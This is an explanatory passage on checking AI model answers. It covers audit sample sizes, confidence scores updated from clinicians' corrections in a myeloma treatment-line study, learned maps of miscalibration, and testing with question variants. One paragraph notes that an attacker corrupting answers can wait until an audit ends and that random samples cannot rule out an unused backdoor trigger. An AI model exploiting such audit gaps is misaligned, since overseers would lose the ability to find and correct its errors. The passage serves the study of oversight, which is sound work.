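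The calculation also holds only if the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers catch half of the errors they see, 300 checks that find no errors support only the claim that the error rate is below 2%. This is a realistic concern because people often accept confident wrong answers. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has reached a decision should help.

A random audit is poor at finding rare groups of errors. Suppose 100 of the 700,000 confident answers belong to a group that the model always gets wrong. An audit of 3,000 answers has a 65% chance of including none of them. If it includes one, that answer will be among about 30 errors, with nothing to show that it belongs to a group. To support the claim that the error rate is below 1% in each group, the overseer needs to check 300 answers per group and find no errors. For the 15 test villages in the Bengali land registers, that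 would take 4,500 checks.

The same numbers apply if an attacker corrupts 100 answers. The attacker can also wait until an audit is over, and a sample of past answers can't rule out a trigger that nobody has used yet.

### Confidence based on clinicians' corrections

Review can also improve the confidence scores if each correction changes the model's confidence in similar answers. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the treatment records of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

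Cancer researchers divide a patient's treatment into numbered "lines". A new line usually begins when doctors change the drugs because the disease has progressed, but a planned transplant or a pause may belong to the existing line. Clinicians normally decide by reading each record. Researchers at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb gave written rules to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had it decide whether each change of treatment began a new line.

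The model made 56 errors on 780 changes. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes but only 5% of the errors. Changes involving a transplant made up 9% of the total but 34% of the errors, because the right decision often depends on a reason the record does not state.

The method groups similar changes by whether the main drugs were switched, added, removed or repeated, and calculates confidence from the clinicians' decisions in each group. If clinicians have judged n changes in a group and called a of them new lines, the method estimates the chance of a new line as

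r = (a + 1)/(n + 2).

The starting estimate π of the chance that the model is wrong is then 1 − r if the model chose "new line" and r if it chose "same line". The method combines π with the model's record on decisions of the same type in that group. If clinicians have reviewed m of these and overturned e, the estimated chance of error is

(e + 4π)/(m + 4).

The starting estimate counts as much as four reviewed decisions. Suppose clinicians have judged 18 changes in a group and called 15 new lines, so r = 16/20 = 0.8. The model chose "same line" for four of the 18, and clinicians overturned three of these. For the next "same line" decision in this group, the estimated chance of error is (3 + 4 × 0.8)/(4 + 4) = 0.78, so the confidence is 0.22. The model chose "new line" for the other 14 and clinicians overturned two, so the next "new line" decision gets a confidence of 0.84.

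Each patient's confidence score is the product of the confidence scores for all of that patient's changes. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores. The method then updates its estimates and adds the clinicians' decisions to the model's instructions before the next round begins.

Clinicians had already labelled every record, so Oni and colleagues could simulate the review and compare ways of choosing patients. They ran the simulation on 100 random samples of 100 patients each, with seven patients reviewed per round. The *residual error* is the share of all patients who are unreviewed and have at least one wrong decision.

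| How the review chose patients | Patients reviewed before residual error stayed at or below 5% | Unreviewed patients with no errors, after 28% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 62.2% | 77.7% |
| Lowest evidence-based confidence | 44.6% | 85.4% |
| Known errors only (ideal) | 29.8% | 93.6% |

Stated confidence did worse partly because it hardly varied. The model rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 for 96% of its decisions, so a patient's score depended mostly on the number of treatment changes.

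In practice, clinicians can't see the residual error, so they need an estimate to know when to stop reviewing. The method adds up 1 minus the confidence for every unreviewed patient and divides by the cohort size. With evidence-based confidence, this estimate fell to 5% after a median of 56% of patients had been reviewed. The true residual error had already fallen to 5% at 42%, so clinicians would have reviewed more patients than necessary. At the stopping point, the true error was 2.1%, and it did not exceed 5% in any of the 100 simulations.

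The error estimated from stated confidence did not reach 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84% of patients, whereas the true error reached 5% at 63%. This wasted clinicians' time but did not hide errors. Stated confidence is often too high, but here it was too low, probably in large part because the ratings for each patient's changes were multiplied together. A patient with six changes, each rated 9 out of 10, gets a confidence of 0.9⁶ = 0.53, although the model got every change right for about 70% of patients.

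The 2.1% is a share of the whole cohort, but all of those errors are among the 44% of patients whom nobody reviewed, so about one in twenty of the accepted records was still wrong. These are the new system's confident errors, in which the model was wrong about a kind of change it usually gets right. A random audit of the accepted patients would test whether the estimate holds for them too.

The study is also small. The 100 simulations reused the same 136 patients, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the method would perform at another hospital or with another disease.

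### Learning where confidence misleads

Oni and colleagues could group treatment changes by drug, but for general questions we may not know which groupings matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method found hidden groups in the confidence of twelve language models. It learns these groups from answers already marked as right or wrong.

One search method starts by subtracting each answer's confidence from its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At 0.9 confidence, a right answer gives 0.1 and a wrong one gives −0.9. A single difference reveals little, but the average over similar questions can show a pattern. If 15 of 20 answers to similar questions at 0.9 confidence are right, the average is −0.15, so the true chance of being right is nearer 0.75.

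The hard part is deciding which questions are similar. A small network uses the model's internal activations for each question to place it on a map. Training rewards maps on which the local averages are far from zero, which happens when overconfident answers lie near other overconfident answers. The network could also achieve this by placing every question far from the others, so training penalizes neighbourhoods with too few questions.

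Researchers can use the resulting map to correct a model's confidence as well as to find where it is miscalibrated. Ordinary rescaling improved calibration overall but often made it worse on questions where the model had been well calibrated. Correcting each neighbourhood separately reduced the error in the poorly calibrated neighbourhoods without that side effect. In several model families, the larger models had more uneven calibration, perhaps because their abilities improve faster in some subjects than in others.

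This method needs far more labelled answers than most overseers have. The datasets contained about 12,000 to 193,000 examples, and 80% of each went into training. The method is also unsuited to very rare groups, because its penalty discourages neighbourhoods with fewer than about 20 questions in a training batch of 1,024, or roughly 2% of the data. An overseer could use it to find a large, moderately overconfident group, but not 100 bad answers among 700,000.

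### Asking again with small changes

Testers can also look for errors by varying questions that a model seems to answer well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would succeed on one try, on four tries at the same question, and on four tries at all four variants.

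| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The last column is lower partly because a model has more chances to fail in 16 tries than in one, which is also why the method finds errors. A tester who asked GPT-6.2 Astra one question from each of the 136 families, once, would see about three failures on average. A tester who asked every variant four times would see a failure in about ten families.

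For the best model, varying the question mattered much more than repeating it. When asked the same question four times, the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers only 0.4% of the time, and four wrong answers 2.1% of the time. Repeating a question would therefore give little warning of most of its errors, unless the wrong answers differed from one another. Repetition exposed much more in weaker models.

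Kelly and colleagues used a language model to judge whether wrong answers expressed any doubt, though they did not measure confidence. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second judge found less hedging for all three companies. Most of the wrong answers would therefore have looked confident to a reader.

The results only partly support the idea that errors come in groups. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants. In most families where one of the twelve best models failed at all, it failed just one of the four questions, so a search limited to close variants of a known error would often find nothing. The errors were more concentrated by cause, with 73% of wrong answers coming from misreading an image. Different models also tended to fail the same variant, so a second model would often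 have missed the error too. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

These failure rates overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. The approach also requires an answer key, because the variants often have different right answers, and an overseer who doesn't know them cannot tell from a changed answer that something is wrong.

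People also make mistakes. Individual human testers were right 90.8% of the time on the original question in each family, less often than the best models. But in the larger set of candidate questions, people did best on images, where the models did worst. People did worst on mathematics and language, where the models did better. So when two answers have the same confidence, a human check is probably more useful on the one that depends on an image.
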